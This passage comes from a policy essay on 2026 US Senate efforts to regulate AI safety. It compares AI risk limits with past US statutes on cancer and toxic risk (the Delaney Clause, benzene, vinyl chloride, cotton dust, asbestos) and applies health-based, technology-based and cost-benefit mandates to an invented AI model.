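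The talks then stalled. By September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar were saying that their committee would not act before the November election. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the parties had not agreed on a bill and that the delay frustrated him (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

On September 24, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, and Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident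 posed an imminent threat to national security.

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Cruz objected. Days earlier, Warner had told reporters that passage "probably won't happen" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

Cruz gave several reasons, according to Roll Call. He said the bill would grant too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the "patchwork" of state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and said Congress should not legislate hastily or in a closed manner.

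### Blame avoidance and the other explanations

Blame avoidance is a poor explanation for the failure of Warner's bill. Senators who cared only about blame should have liked the bill, because it would have let them claim credit for AI safety while a board chose the standards and answered for the costs. Cruz also blocked it on the record. Unanimous consent leaves no record of how the other senators would have voted, so the episode is little evidence of whether they were willing to take a position.

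The dispute over state laws is better documented. In 2025 Ted Cruz tried to ban state AI regulation through a budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025). A year later he still wanted a federal law to override state rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed overriding them if the federal standard was too weak. This conflict could have prevented a deal even if every senator had agreed on how much risk to accept.

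White House opposition gave Republicans another reason to hold back. President Trump said on September 14 that the government already had adequate powers over AI companies, and Rozen inferred that he would not sign a new law. The next day, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves. On the day Cruz objected, Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord. Senators who voted for binding rules would have defied the president for a bill that might never become law. Some may have feared blame from the president and his supporters rather than from voters worried about AI deaths.

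Cruz's distrust of agencies also appears to predate the bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* records a speech he gave while Democrats still controlled the Senate, in which he warned that regulation could put the United States behind China. This consistency makes his stated reasons harder to dismiss as excuses. But involving judges would not make Congress choose how much risk to tolerate either, because if the law required only "reasonable" precautions, judges would have to decide how much risk was reasonable.

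Throughout the debate, senators disagreed about who should hold power. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, while Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, wanted regulation to start with the industry. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the main fight in the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks was over who would run the tests. None of the reports describes a senator proposing a permitted probability of catastrophe or objecting to one that someone else had proposed.

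Blame avoidance is most plausible as an explanation for that silence, but uncertainty could explain it too. A senator might see little point in voting for a limit of 1 in 100,000 when nobody can reliably measure a model against it. The bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, fits this explanation. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models and evaluate risks such as loss of control, which would give Congress evidence before it chose a standard. Solender reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote.

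Members of the House have been willing to state the trade-off in words. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft the U.S. House of Representatives published in June, defined acceptable risk mitigation by reference to a model's anticipated benefits, and the later FRONTIER Act kept a similar test. Its sponsors were evidently prepared to say that some catastrophic risk is worth accepting, the part of the judgment that Tetlock's experiments suggest would cause outrage, but they left it to others to say how much.

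## What happened when US statutes fixed the level of risk themselves

Congress was more willing to settle how much risk is tolerable when the danger was cancer. The Delaney Clause of 1958 set the tolerated risk at zero for food additives that cause cancer. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". Scientists could not identify a completely safe dose of most carcinogens, so either law, read literally, could have banned things people wanted to keep. Officials, judges and later Congresses spent decades dealing with that problem.

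### A tolerance of zero

The Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney of New York, bars regulators from treating a food additive as safe if they find that it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress added an almost identical clause for colourings in 1960. For other hazards, the law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consider how much of a colouring people will consume and how large a safety factor to apply. But once the FDA finds that a substance causes cancer in a test animal, it must treat that substance as unsafe, however small the risk to people.

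Arthur Flemming, whose department included the FDA, did not want the power to set safe doses for carcinogens. In testimony to Congress quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the leading court decision on the clause, he said that nobody could tell his officials how to establish a safe dose, so they would have no basis for choosing one. If science ever supplied a basis, he thought elected representatives should examine the evidence and decide whether to grant the power. Flemming therefore saw scientific uncertainty as grounds for Congress to keep the decision, although supporters of expert agencies usually cite it as a reason to delegate.

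The clause met its hardest political test in 1977, when the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats on very high doses. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and dieters, diabetics and soft drink makers protested. Congress had voted for zero risk in general but would not accept the consequences for a product that millions of voters used. That year it suspended the ban for 18 months and required a warning label instead. It kept extending the suspension, and in 2000 it dropped the label requirement too, after government scientists had concluded that the rat tumours did not indicate a danger to people.

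Cosmetic dyes had no such public support. In 1986 the FDA approved Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19 for cosmetics, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel estimated that users' lifetime cancer risk was at most 1 in 9 million for the red dye and 1 in 19 billion for the orange. The FDA relied on *de minimis*, the legal principle that trivial matters can be disregarded, and proposed to apply it to any lifetime risk below 1 in a million. The consumer group Public Citizen sued.

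The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, agreed that the risks were trivial. It cited an estimate that eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days carries a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million, nine times the risk from the red dye. It still ruled, "with some reluctance", that Congress had left no room for exceptions. The judges noted that the clause could make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to one that was toxic in some other way and carried a risk of 1 in 10 million.

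The judges still found Congress's choice understandable, because members had been alarmed about cancer, had seen little value in colourings beyond what Delaney called "eye appeal", and had expected to correct any mistakes themselves. AI causes similar alarm, but the benefits at stake are not so minor, and much of the argument over AI risk is about how much benefit a strict limit would give up.

### Ways around the clause, and repairs to it

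Officials had been softening the clause for years. In 1960 Congress let established dyes stay on sale for two and a half years while manufacturers tested them, and allowed the government to extend the period. Three dyes still had this provisional status 27 years later. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* describes how the FDA replaced a no-risk principle with a minimal-risk one in the mid-1980s. After Public Citizen sued, the FDA argued that a substance could cause tumours in animals without "inducing" cancer in the legal sense, but the court rejected this reading. The Justice Department (1995) advised that the FDA could not declare "no residue" of a carcinogen in meat when a test had found residue, even if the risk was insignificant.

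By the FDA's estimates, banning the two dyes would have saved almost nobody, so its officials had a respectable reason to look for an exception. But they were setting a tolerance, which the statute did not allow them to do, and presenting it as an interpretation of the statute's wording.

A carcinogenic pesticide could be legal on grapes but illegal in raisins, because two sections of the law treated the same residue differently. *Pesticides*, a 1994 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that one section let the EPA set limits for residues on raw crops. Another applied the Delaney Clause to certain processed foods, including ready-to-eat foods in which processing had concentrated a residue above the raw limit.

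The EPA tried to reconcile the two by treating a lifetime risk of 1 in a million or less as negligible. In 1988 it found that four pesticides it had approved were carcinogens, but it refused to revoke the approvals because the risk was so small. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the clause allowed no such exception.

The ruling also threatened the use of pesticides on raw crops, because the EPA's policy was to cancel a pesticide's approval for a raw crop if it could not approve the residue in food made from that crop. A state official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that farmers used benomyl, one of the four pesticides, on about 40 Californian crops that were sent for processing. GAO found that, as of 1994, the EPA had still not revoked the raw-crop approvals.

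Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in 1996, in a law that passed without a recorded vote against it. The new standard was "reasonable certainty" that no harm would result, a phrase the FDA already used to define the safety of colourings. A House committee report indicated that a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in a million would meet the standard, but the statute gave no figure. It allowed the EPA to accept a higher risk where a pesticide prevented a greater danger to health or a serious disruption of the food supply, as long as the lifetime risk was no more than twice the normal limit.

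Congress has not softened the clause for colourings, which still forces bans. In 1990 the FDA ended the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics because of thyroid tumours in rats, but left its separate approval for food in place. Campaigners petitioned against the food approval in 2022, and the FDA revoked it in 2025. The FDA attributed the tumours to a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, but concluded that the clause required the ban anyway (Federal Register, 2025). The law firm Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025) notes that other countries still allow some uses of the dye. In November 2026, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives*, the FDA used the clause again, against a solvent in inks for marking fruit and vegetables.

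These cases also show that outsiders can enforce an absolute rule, which is its main strength. Petitioners had to show the FDA only that Red No. 3 caused cancer in an animal, not that it endangered people, and a court would then have had no other factors to weigh. The weakness is that someone has to make that finding and act on it. The FDA acted on the rat tumours by banning the dye in cosmetics, but left it approved for food for another 35 years.

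Whether Congress fixed the clause seems to have depended on whom it hurt. Saccharin users got relief within months, and farmers and food companies got it within four years of *Les v. Reilly*, but dye makers never did. A ban on a popular AI model would probably provoke a reaction closer to the one over saccharin.

### Why the EPA regulated so few air pollutants

Engineers use a margin of safety to make a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. Thompson's *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation* traces how Congress applied the idea to public health in 1970, requiring an "adequate" margin for common air pollutants and an "ample" one for hazardous pollutants. A margin works best when someone knows the level at which harm begins. Unless there was strong evidence otherwise, the EPA assumed that a carcinogen had no such level, so only a limit of zero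 would be completely safe. In 1979, it concluded that limits of zero would end coal and nuclear power, steelmaking, oil refining and the mining of almost every mineral.

The agency tried to avoid that outcome when it regulated vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), 4.6 million people lived around plants that emitted the gas, and the EPA estimated that it caused up to 20 cancers a year among them. In 1976 the agency required the best available control technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95%. That would leave up to one cancer a year, but the EPA did not say whether this was acceptable.

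An environmental group sued, arguing that the statute called for a limit based on health. The EPA settled by agreeing to propose stricter limits and an eventual goal of zero emissions. It published the proposal in 1977, took no final action for more than seven years, and withdrew it in 1985.

Between 1970 and 1990, the EPA listed only eight pollutants as hazardous and set standards for seven of them. Once it listed a pollutant, it had to propose a limit and then adopt one within a fixed period, unless it found that the pollutant was not hazardous after all. The easiest way to avoid choosing between closing factories and openly accepting some number of cancers was to leave a pollutant off the list.

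The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008) attributes the short list to unrealistic deadlines and scientific uncertainty. Marchant and Brownell (1989), in *Vinyl Chloride*, emphasise a dispute over which factors the EPA could consider and how much risk was acceptable. The two explanations support each other. If scientists could have identified a safe dose, the EPA could have set its limits below that dose without anyone deciding how much risk to accept. Because they could not, any limit above zero meant accepting some risk, and Congress had not said who should choose the acceptable level or how.

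The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), another environmental group, challenged the withdrawal of the vinyl chloride proposal. A D.C. Circuit panel sided with the agency in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1986), but the full court reheard the case and rejected both sides' readings of the law. Judge Robert Bork, writing for the court, found that Congress had considered a ban and dropped it, so the law did not require zero emissions. Citing a Supreme Court case about benzene in workplaces, he held that "safe" does not mean free of risk. But he also held that the EPA had to judge what was safe and could not just judge what technology could achieve. The agency's lawyer had told the court that if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the EPA could set the limit at 99 if going lower would cost far too much.

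The court instead required two steps. The EPA first decides what level of risk is acceptable "in the world in which we live", considering only health. It then sets the actual limit at or below that level, to leave an ample margin for what scientists do not know. In this second step it may consider cost and feasibility. The court did not name an acceptable level or prescribe a method for finding one, so the EPA had to state one itself, seventeen years after Congress passed the law.

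### Two numbers for benzene

The EPA decided how to judge acceptable risk in a rule on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) describes the four options on which the agency had asked for comments. It could judge each case separately, or it could set a fixed limit of one expected cancer case a year, an individual lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, or an individual lifetime risk of 1 in a million. Most commenters preferred either case-by-case judgment or the 1-in-a-million limit, and the EPA combined elements of all four options.

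In the first step, the EPA would presume that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person. This hypothetical person breathes the highest estimated concentration near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. Environment Reporter put the average American's lifetime risk of cancer at about 25%, so an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 would raise it to about 25.01%. In the second step, the EPA would try to reduce the risk to 1 in a million or less for as many people as possible, taking cost into account.

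The EPA called the first number a benchmark and said it was not a "rigid line". The agency could reject a lower risk if many people were exposed, and accept a higher one if the estimates were uncertain. To support its choice, it cited its own earlier decisions and a survey of risks that people already live with. The lifetime risks in the survey ran from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, so almost any limit would have fallen within that range. The EPA concluded that no single factor could define an acceptable risk in all circumstances.

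The benchmarks nevertheless changed what factories had to do. At plants that recover chemicals from coke production, the highest individual cancer risk was about 7 in 1,000. The EPA required controls that would cut it to 2 in 10,000 and reduce expected cancers from about two a year to one every 20 years. The remaining risk was still twice the benchmark, but the agency accepted it because it believed its emission estimates were too high. For the same reason, it left its rules on leaking equipment unchanged, despite an estimated risk of 6 in 10,000.

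The EPA considered cost in the second step. It rejected an extra measure for benzene storage tanks that would have cost about $1.3 million a year and prevented one cancer per century, or about $130 million per case. Overall, it estimated that more than 99% of people living within 50 kilometres of the sources would face a risk of about 1 in a million or less. The agency accepted risks above its benchmark for coke plants and leaking equipment, but each time it published the estimated risk and explained its decision. For vinyl chloride, it had published an estimate but given no such explanation.

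### What Congress did with the numbers in 1990

Congress rewrote this part of the Clean Air Act the following year. It listed 191 pollutants itself, so the EPA could no longer avoid regulating them by declining to list them. It also told the agency to base its first standards on technology. New plants had to match the best-controlled similar plant, and existing plants had to do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12%. Within eight years, the EPA had to check the remaining risk. If the most exposed person still faced a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more, the agency had to "promulgate standards".

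The statute does not say whether those standards must bring the risk below 1 in a million. That question reached the D.C. Circuit in 2008, in a case about 238 plants that make or use synthetic organic chemicals. The EPA had issued a technology standard for them in 1994. In 2006, four years after the deadline for the risk check, it found that nobody faced a risk above 1 in 10,000 and readopted the standard unchanged. The NRDC sued, arguing that Congress had required the EPA to bring the risk below 1 in a million.

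The court ruled for the EPA. It held that a risk above 1 in a million requires the agency to hold a rulemaking, but that the resulting rule need only provide an ample margin of safety. In 1990 Congress had chosen the House's looser version of the bill over the Senate's, which set a firm limit for carcinogens. Congress had also provided that the new section would not affect the EPA's interpretation in the benzene rule, which it cited by page. The statute therefore supported the 1 in 10,000 that the EPA had chosen as a flexible benchmark, while the stricter number in the statute's own text only triggered a review.

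The judges called the provision a "deliberately ambiguous compromise". That fits the account of legislators as people who avoid blame, since a member could tell environmentalists that the law included the 1 in a million figure and tell manufacturers that it did not require meeting it. The court might decide differently now, because it upheld the EPA's reading as reasonable under a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

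Congress's technology requirement left the EPA less freedom than its risk number did. When the agency tried to create a special category for plants it considered low-risk, the D.C. Circuit (2007) held that it had no authority to do so. The risk check depended heavily on the EPA's own estimates. For the 238 chemical plants, the agency used data volunteered by the industry, with responses from 44% of sources, and the court accepted this as reasonable. After losing the case, NRDC (2008) announced a campaign to make the agency reopen scores of its toxic air rules.

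### How far cancer resembles an AI catastrophe

Estimates of cancer risk are uncertain because researchers often extrapolate in a straight line from tumours observed in workers or animals at high doses to the much smaller doses the public receives. The D.C. Circuit remarked that a straight line implies a risk from even the smallest dose because of the arithmetic, not because of evidence about such doses. The EPA still regulated with these estimates by making cautious assumptions and treating the results as upper bounds. Uncertainty alone is therefore a weak reason to reject risk limits for AI.

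The line for benzene, however, starts from real cases of leukaemia, and no one has comparable observations of AI catastrophes. The EPA can also model how a gas spreads from a chimney, whereas a person trying to misuse an AI system would look for gaps in the controls.

A more basic problem with the cancer benchmarks is that they don't distinguish a risk of scattered deaths from a risk of everyone dying at once. Suppose that each of about 340 million Americans faced a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000. If the cause were pollution, about 34,000 of them would die of it over a lifetime, in many different places and years, and the EPA could tighten its rules as evidence accumulated. If the cause were a single event that would kill everyone, there would be a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of no deaths, but if the event happened, no one would survive to correct the rules. Each person's risk and the expected number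 of deaths are the same in both cases, so the EPA's main measures for benzene would be the same too.

Copying the cancer numbers into an AI law would also allow surprisingly frequent disasters. If every American faced a 1 in a million lifetime risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, about five people would die a year on average. A disaster that killed 1,000 people every 200 years or so would stay within that limit. The invented country's limit, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of such a disaster, is about 500 times stricter. A limit on catastrophic risk therefore has to specify the size of the event as well as the risk to each person.

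AI regulators could copy the process that produced the benzene numbers more easily than the numbers themselves. An agency proposed a tolerance, defined the hypothetical person whose risk it would measure, and applied both to real factories. Congress could then endorse the result with some idea of what it would require. An AI agency could follow the same steps, but it would learn less from its early applications because nobody could count the catastrophes it had prevented.

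Congress and the courts also had time to correct their mistakes. Congress could lift the saccharin ban once the protests began. The court could reopen the vinyl chloride decision after a decade of delay, and the cancers that occurred in the meantime were few enough for the country to absorb. Lawmakers could likewise loosen an AI limit that proved too strict, but if they set one too loosely, a catastrophe might be the first clear evidence of the mistake.

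## Choosing between health-based, technology-based and cost-benefit mandates

Most American risk statutes express the acceptable level of risk in words such as "safe", "feasible" or "unreasonable" instead of numbers. These words determine what an agency has to prove before it can regulate, and what it has to ignore.

Under a health-based mandate, the agency has to show that people face too much risk and that its rule would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It may not accept more risk to save money. The "ample margin of safety" in the Clean Air Act of 1970 began as this type of mandate. Under a technology-based mandate, the agency requires the best protection companies can achieve. It has to show that the controls work and that the industry can afford them, but it may not weaken the rule even if the lives saved seem worth less than the money spent. Under a cost-benefit mandate, such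 as the test in the FRONTIER Act, the agency may consider almost anything, but it has to weigh the harm it would prevent against what the public would give up.

### Benzene and the meaning of "significant"

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 combines a health-based mandate with a technology-based one. It requires the Labor Department to set limits on toxic substances that protect every worker's health "to the extent feasible". Because nobody could prove that any dose of a carcinogen was safe, the department's safety agency, OSHA, presumed that none was and set the limit at the lowest level industry could achieve. In 1978 it applied this policy to benzene, cutting the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

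OSHA had strong evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at high concentrations, but little evidence about its effects at 10 parts per million. Only one study, by Dow Chemical, suggested a danger at such levels. It found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be normal, but the researchers thought other chemicals might have been responsible. OSHA said it could not estimate how many cases the new limit would prevent, while an industry witness estimated at most one leukaemia and one other cancer death every six years. OSHA estimated that companies would spend about $266 million on equipment and up to $205 million on first-year running costs, and that 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

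The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices on the winning side but not a majority of the court. He held that OSHA could set a limit only after finding that workers faced a "significant risk" without it. He reasoned that driving a car carries some risk, but few people would call it unsafe.

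For example, Stevens said that a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant. The two figures are a million times apart, but the first is the risk from a single drink and the second is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who drank four glasses a day for 70 years would take about 100,000 drinks. At 1 in a billion per drink, the lifetime risk would be about 1 in 10,000, the level the EPA later set as its benchmark for benzene in outdoor air.

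Stevens was probably only illustrating the extremes, and he said that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". But Congress had not chosen a number, and OSHA had tried to avoid choosing one, so the agency still came to use the 1 in 1,000 from his example, applied over a working life, as a guide to which risks are significant.

The plurality also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. Under the same rule, an AI regulator would have to show that there was probably a significant chance of a catastrophe, not that a catastrophe was more likely than not. Stevens added that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty. But OSHA lost even though it could cite workers who had died of leukaemia after breathing benzene, and an AI regulator would have no such deaths to cite.

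In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with estimates of the risk. The Supreme Court's decision therefore led to a better justification for the same limit, but workers waited nine more years for the protection.

### Cotton dust and the meaning of "feasible"

The benzene decision left open whether OSHA also had to compare costs with benefits once it had found a significant risk. Justice Lewis Powell thought it did, according to ELR's summary of *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. The textile industry made a similar argument a year later against a limit on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis.

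The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Citing dictionaries, it read "feasible" to mean "capable of being done". The court held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by placing workers' health above everything except considerations that would make protecting it unachievable, so OSHA could not substitute a different balance. Congress had made a value judgment that bound the agency without choosing a number.

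The judgment favoured workers but still left them at risk. OSHA had limited dust in yarn mills to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and expected 13% of yarn workers to develop at least a mild form of byssinosis even at that level. The industry's preferred limit of 500 would have raised the figure to 25%. A union had asked for 100, but OSHA found this beyond the industry's technical capabilities. It gave weaving rooms a looser limit of 750, partly because dust controls there might not be feasible "even with massive expenditures".

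Stevens had suggested that a 1 in 1,000 risk of death might be significant. In the yarn mills, OSHA lawfully accepted a 130 in 1,000 risk of a disease whose mildest form is much less serious than death, but which can become disabling. A technology-based mandate can leave a large risk in place because the limit depends on what engineers can do. It can also require heavy spending for a small gain. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case, OSHA expected the cotton dust rule to cost the industry $656.5 million. Once the risk was significant, that cost would have been too high only if the industry could not pay it.

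Feasibility is a stricter standard than best practice because it lets an agency require protection that no company has yet adopted, as long as companies are capable of it. Under a best-practice standard, the agency can require only what leading companies already do, as with the Clean Air Act's rule that existing plants match the best-performing 12%.

### Asbestos and the price of a life

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to act against chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk", using the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection. The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 banned almost all products containing it. It predicted that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $5.5 million per life.

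The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the ban. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) interpreted "unreasonable" as requiring a balance, under which the EPA could regulate if the severity of an injury, multiplied by its likelihood, outweighed the burden of the rule. He then looked at each product separately, and for some the ban cost much more per life saved than the average. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. Banning asbestos shingles would cost at least $23 million and save about a third of a life. Smith wrote that judges should not decide how much to spend on preventing a death, but he plainly thought these sums were too high.

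The EPA also lost on brakes and similar products, where its evidence was strongest. These products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths it hoped to prevent, and Smith praised its work on them. But he wrote that a death counts the same whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. The agency had not studied whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would cause more road accidents, despite credible evidence that they might. It had also failed to assess the cancer risk from materials that would replace asbestos pipe.

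The procedure Smith required was a more lasting obstacle than the figures. The EPA had compared the existing rules with a world without asbestos. Smith held that it should have started with the least burdensome option and estimated the costs and benefits of each stricter one, and that it could ban a product only if every less burdensome option was inadequate. He also objected that the EPA had counted only the lives saved over 13 years and cited later ones as "unquantified benefits". A 20-year-old worker would still have been at risk more than 30 years after the EPA stopped counting. The EPA could have extended its count, but an AI regulator might have only unquantified benefits to cite, since most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is hard to quantify over any period.

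Rothschild (2024) recounts that the EPA then stopped using the Act to ban chemicals, and that people long considered it a dead letter.

### Taking costs out of the risk finding

Congress rewrote the Act in 2016. It kept the phrase "unreasonable risk" but, as Schmidt explains, split the decision into two stages. The EPA first decides whether a risk is unreasonable, "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", and considers costs only when choosing how to control the risk. "Unreasonable risk", which had meant a balance of costs and benefits in 1991, now described a judgment about health. Congress also deleted the "least burdensome" requirement.

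In 2024 the EPA used the new version to ban several uses of chrysotile, the most common kind of asbestos. It also restricted methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, prohibiting 40 of its 53 uses and allowing the rest under strict controls (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). Both rules came before the Fifth Circuit. The solvent case was the first challenge to the kind of rule the 2016 law requires (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule*).

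In September 2026 the court threw out both the solvent rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. Bergeson (2026) explains in *The East Fork Decision* that the judges found the EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and inconsistent with the best available science. They also held the agency to the law's requirement of "substantial evidence", a tougher standard than courts apply to most agency rules, and said it could not dismiss information in its own record without a robust justification. The EPA still had to prove the risk, even though Congress no longer required it to weigh costs when judging one.

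Two months later, the asbestos ban survived challenges from industry groups, which thought it too strict, and from a union and public health groups, which thought it too weak. Judge Engelhardt (2026) held that none of them had standing to sue, so the court never considered whether the EPA's evidence was good enough.

Since costs no longer affect whether a risk is unreasonable, the definition of the risk has become more important. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes an EPA proposal that would let the agency leave some uses and exposures out of its risk evaluations, reversing the previous administration's practice of assessing the whole chemical. An agency that wants to regulate less can now count fewer exposures instead of more costs. The statute may also change. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026)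 reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate in August 2026 not to weaken it.

### An invented AI model under each mandate

A hypothetical AI model has a 1% chance each year of causing an event that kills 10,000 Americans. On average, that is 100 deaths a year. In a population of about 340 million, each American's risk of dying this way is about 3 in 10 million per year, or about 2 in 100,000 over a 70-year life.

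To apply a cost-benefit mandate, a regulator also needs a dollar value for the deaths. Economists estimate this from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies have used values of about $13 million in recent years. At that value, the model's expected harm is $1.3 billion a year, or just under $4 per American.

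| Mandate | What the regulator compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health-based, with a lifetime limit of 1 in a million | A lifetime risk of about 2 in 100,000 with the limit | Fails, at about 20 times the limit |
| Health-based, with a lifetime limit of 1 in 10,000 | The same risk with the looser limit | Passes, at about a fifth of the limit |
| Technology-based, requiring best practice | The developer's safeguards with the best in the industry | Passes if they match, whatever risk remains |
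| Cost-benefit | Expected harm of $1.3 billion a year with the model's benefits | Passes if the benefits are larger |

A popular model could easily be worth more than $4 a year to the average American. If its developer also followed best practice, the model would pass every test except the strictest. Yet if the yearly chance stayed at 1%, the country would have about an even chance of at least one such disaster within 70 years.

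The health-based and cost-benefit tests, like the EPA's cancer benchmarks, treat deaths in a single disaster the same as scattered ones. Under the proposal to count *n* deaths in one event as *n*² deaths, the expected loss would rise from $1.3 billion to $13 trillion a year. A mandate that only required an agency to weigh costs against benefits would leave the agency to choose between those figures.

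The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If one expert estimates the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the model fails the 1 in a million test under the first estimate and passes under the second. It passes the looser test under both, but only because that test allows any yearly chance below about 4.9%.

A best-practice test avoids the dispute over probability because a developer would pass whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 10%, as long as its competitors did no better. Stelling and colleagues gave the best developer's safety framework a score of only 34%, so matching the leader may be a weak standard. OSHA was in a better position when it regulated cotton mills, because ventilation was available and the agency had data on how much disease cleaner air would prevent.

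The invented country's limit on large events, a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of more than 1,000 deaths, would work better here. The model's risk exceeds that limit a thousandfold by the first expert's estimate and tenfold by the second's, so the two experts could reach the same decision despite disagreeing by a factor of 100.

### The case for each mandate

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis could fairly object that the example gives the regulator only two options, to release the model or block it. Smith criticised the EPA for the same mistake. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would prevent 50 deaths a year on average, a benefit worth $650 million. A regulator doing a proper analysis would require the safeguard if it cost less than that, even though the model's benefits already exceeded its expected harm. A cost-benefit mandate for AI should therefore compare each additional safeguard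 with its cost. A developer that only has to show that a model's total benefits outweigh its total risk could leave out cheap protections.

This mandate also makes an agency consider what would replace a product it restricts. If a regulator blocked one model, some users might switch to another with weaker safeguards, much as drivers might have switched to less reliable brakes. Delaying a model that helps develop medicines could also lead to deaths. An agency with a purely health-based mandate might have to ignore such effects, depending on how the statute defined the risk. The weakness is that a model's benefits are often easier to put in dollars than the chance of a catastrophe, and the company selling it has the sales figures and a reason to exaggerate them.

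A cost-benefit analysis could also leave out the foreign victims of a catastrophe. The EPA's analysis of its asbestos ban excluded effects on other countries, and Smith accepted this because the Act referred to the national economy. An AI statute with similar wording might let a regulator count only the Americans killed in a global pandemic.

Technology-based mandates are the most practical while estimates of AI risk remain poor. An inspector can check whether a developer has installed a safeguard without knowing the yearly chance of disaster. Congress turned to this approach for hazardous air pollutants in 1990. The requirements can also tighten as the leading companies improve. But a rule based on best practice gives those companies some control over how strict it becomes, and they may avoid a costly safeguard if adopting it would make it compulsory. A feasibility mandate reduces this problem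 because the agency can require a safeguard before any company uses it.

Of the three mandates, only a health-based one lets a regulator decide that the best available safeguards are not good enough, however profitable the product. OSHA lacked that power over cotton dust, so it set the strictest limit the mills could achieve and accepted the disease that remained. Blocking a product can also push companies to invent a safer one, as Smith acknowledged. However, an agency may avoid a decision whose consequences seem intolerable, as the EPA did with air pollutants. The argument for this power is still strong for catastrophic risk, because officials can relax a limit that proves too strict but cannot undo a catastrophe.

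A legislature could also use the three approaches in sequence. A technology-based duty could apply before reliable estimates were available. A limit on the probability of large events could then stop a model that remained too dangerous even with the best safeguards, and costs could guide the choice between ways of meeting that limit. The invented model would satisfy the technology-based duty but exceed the limit.

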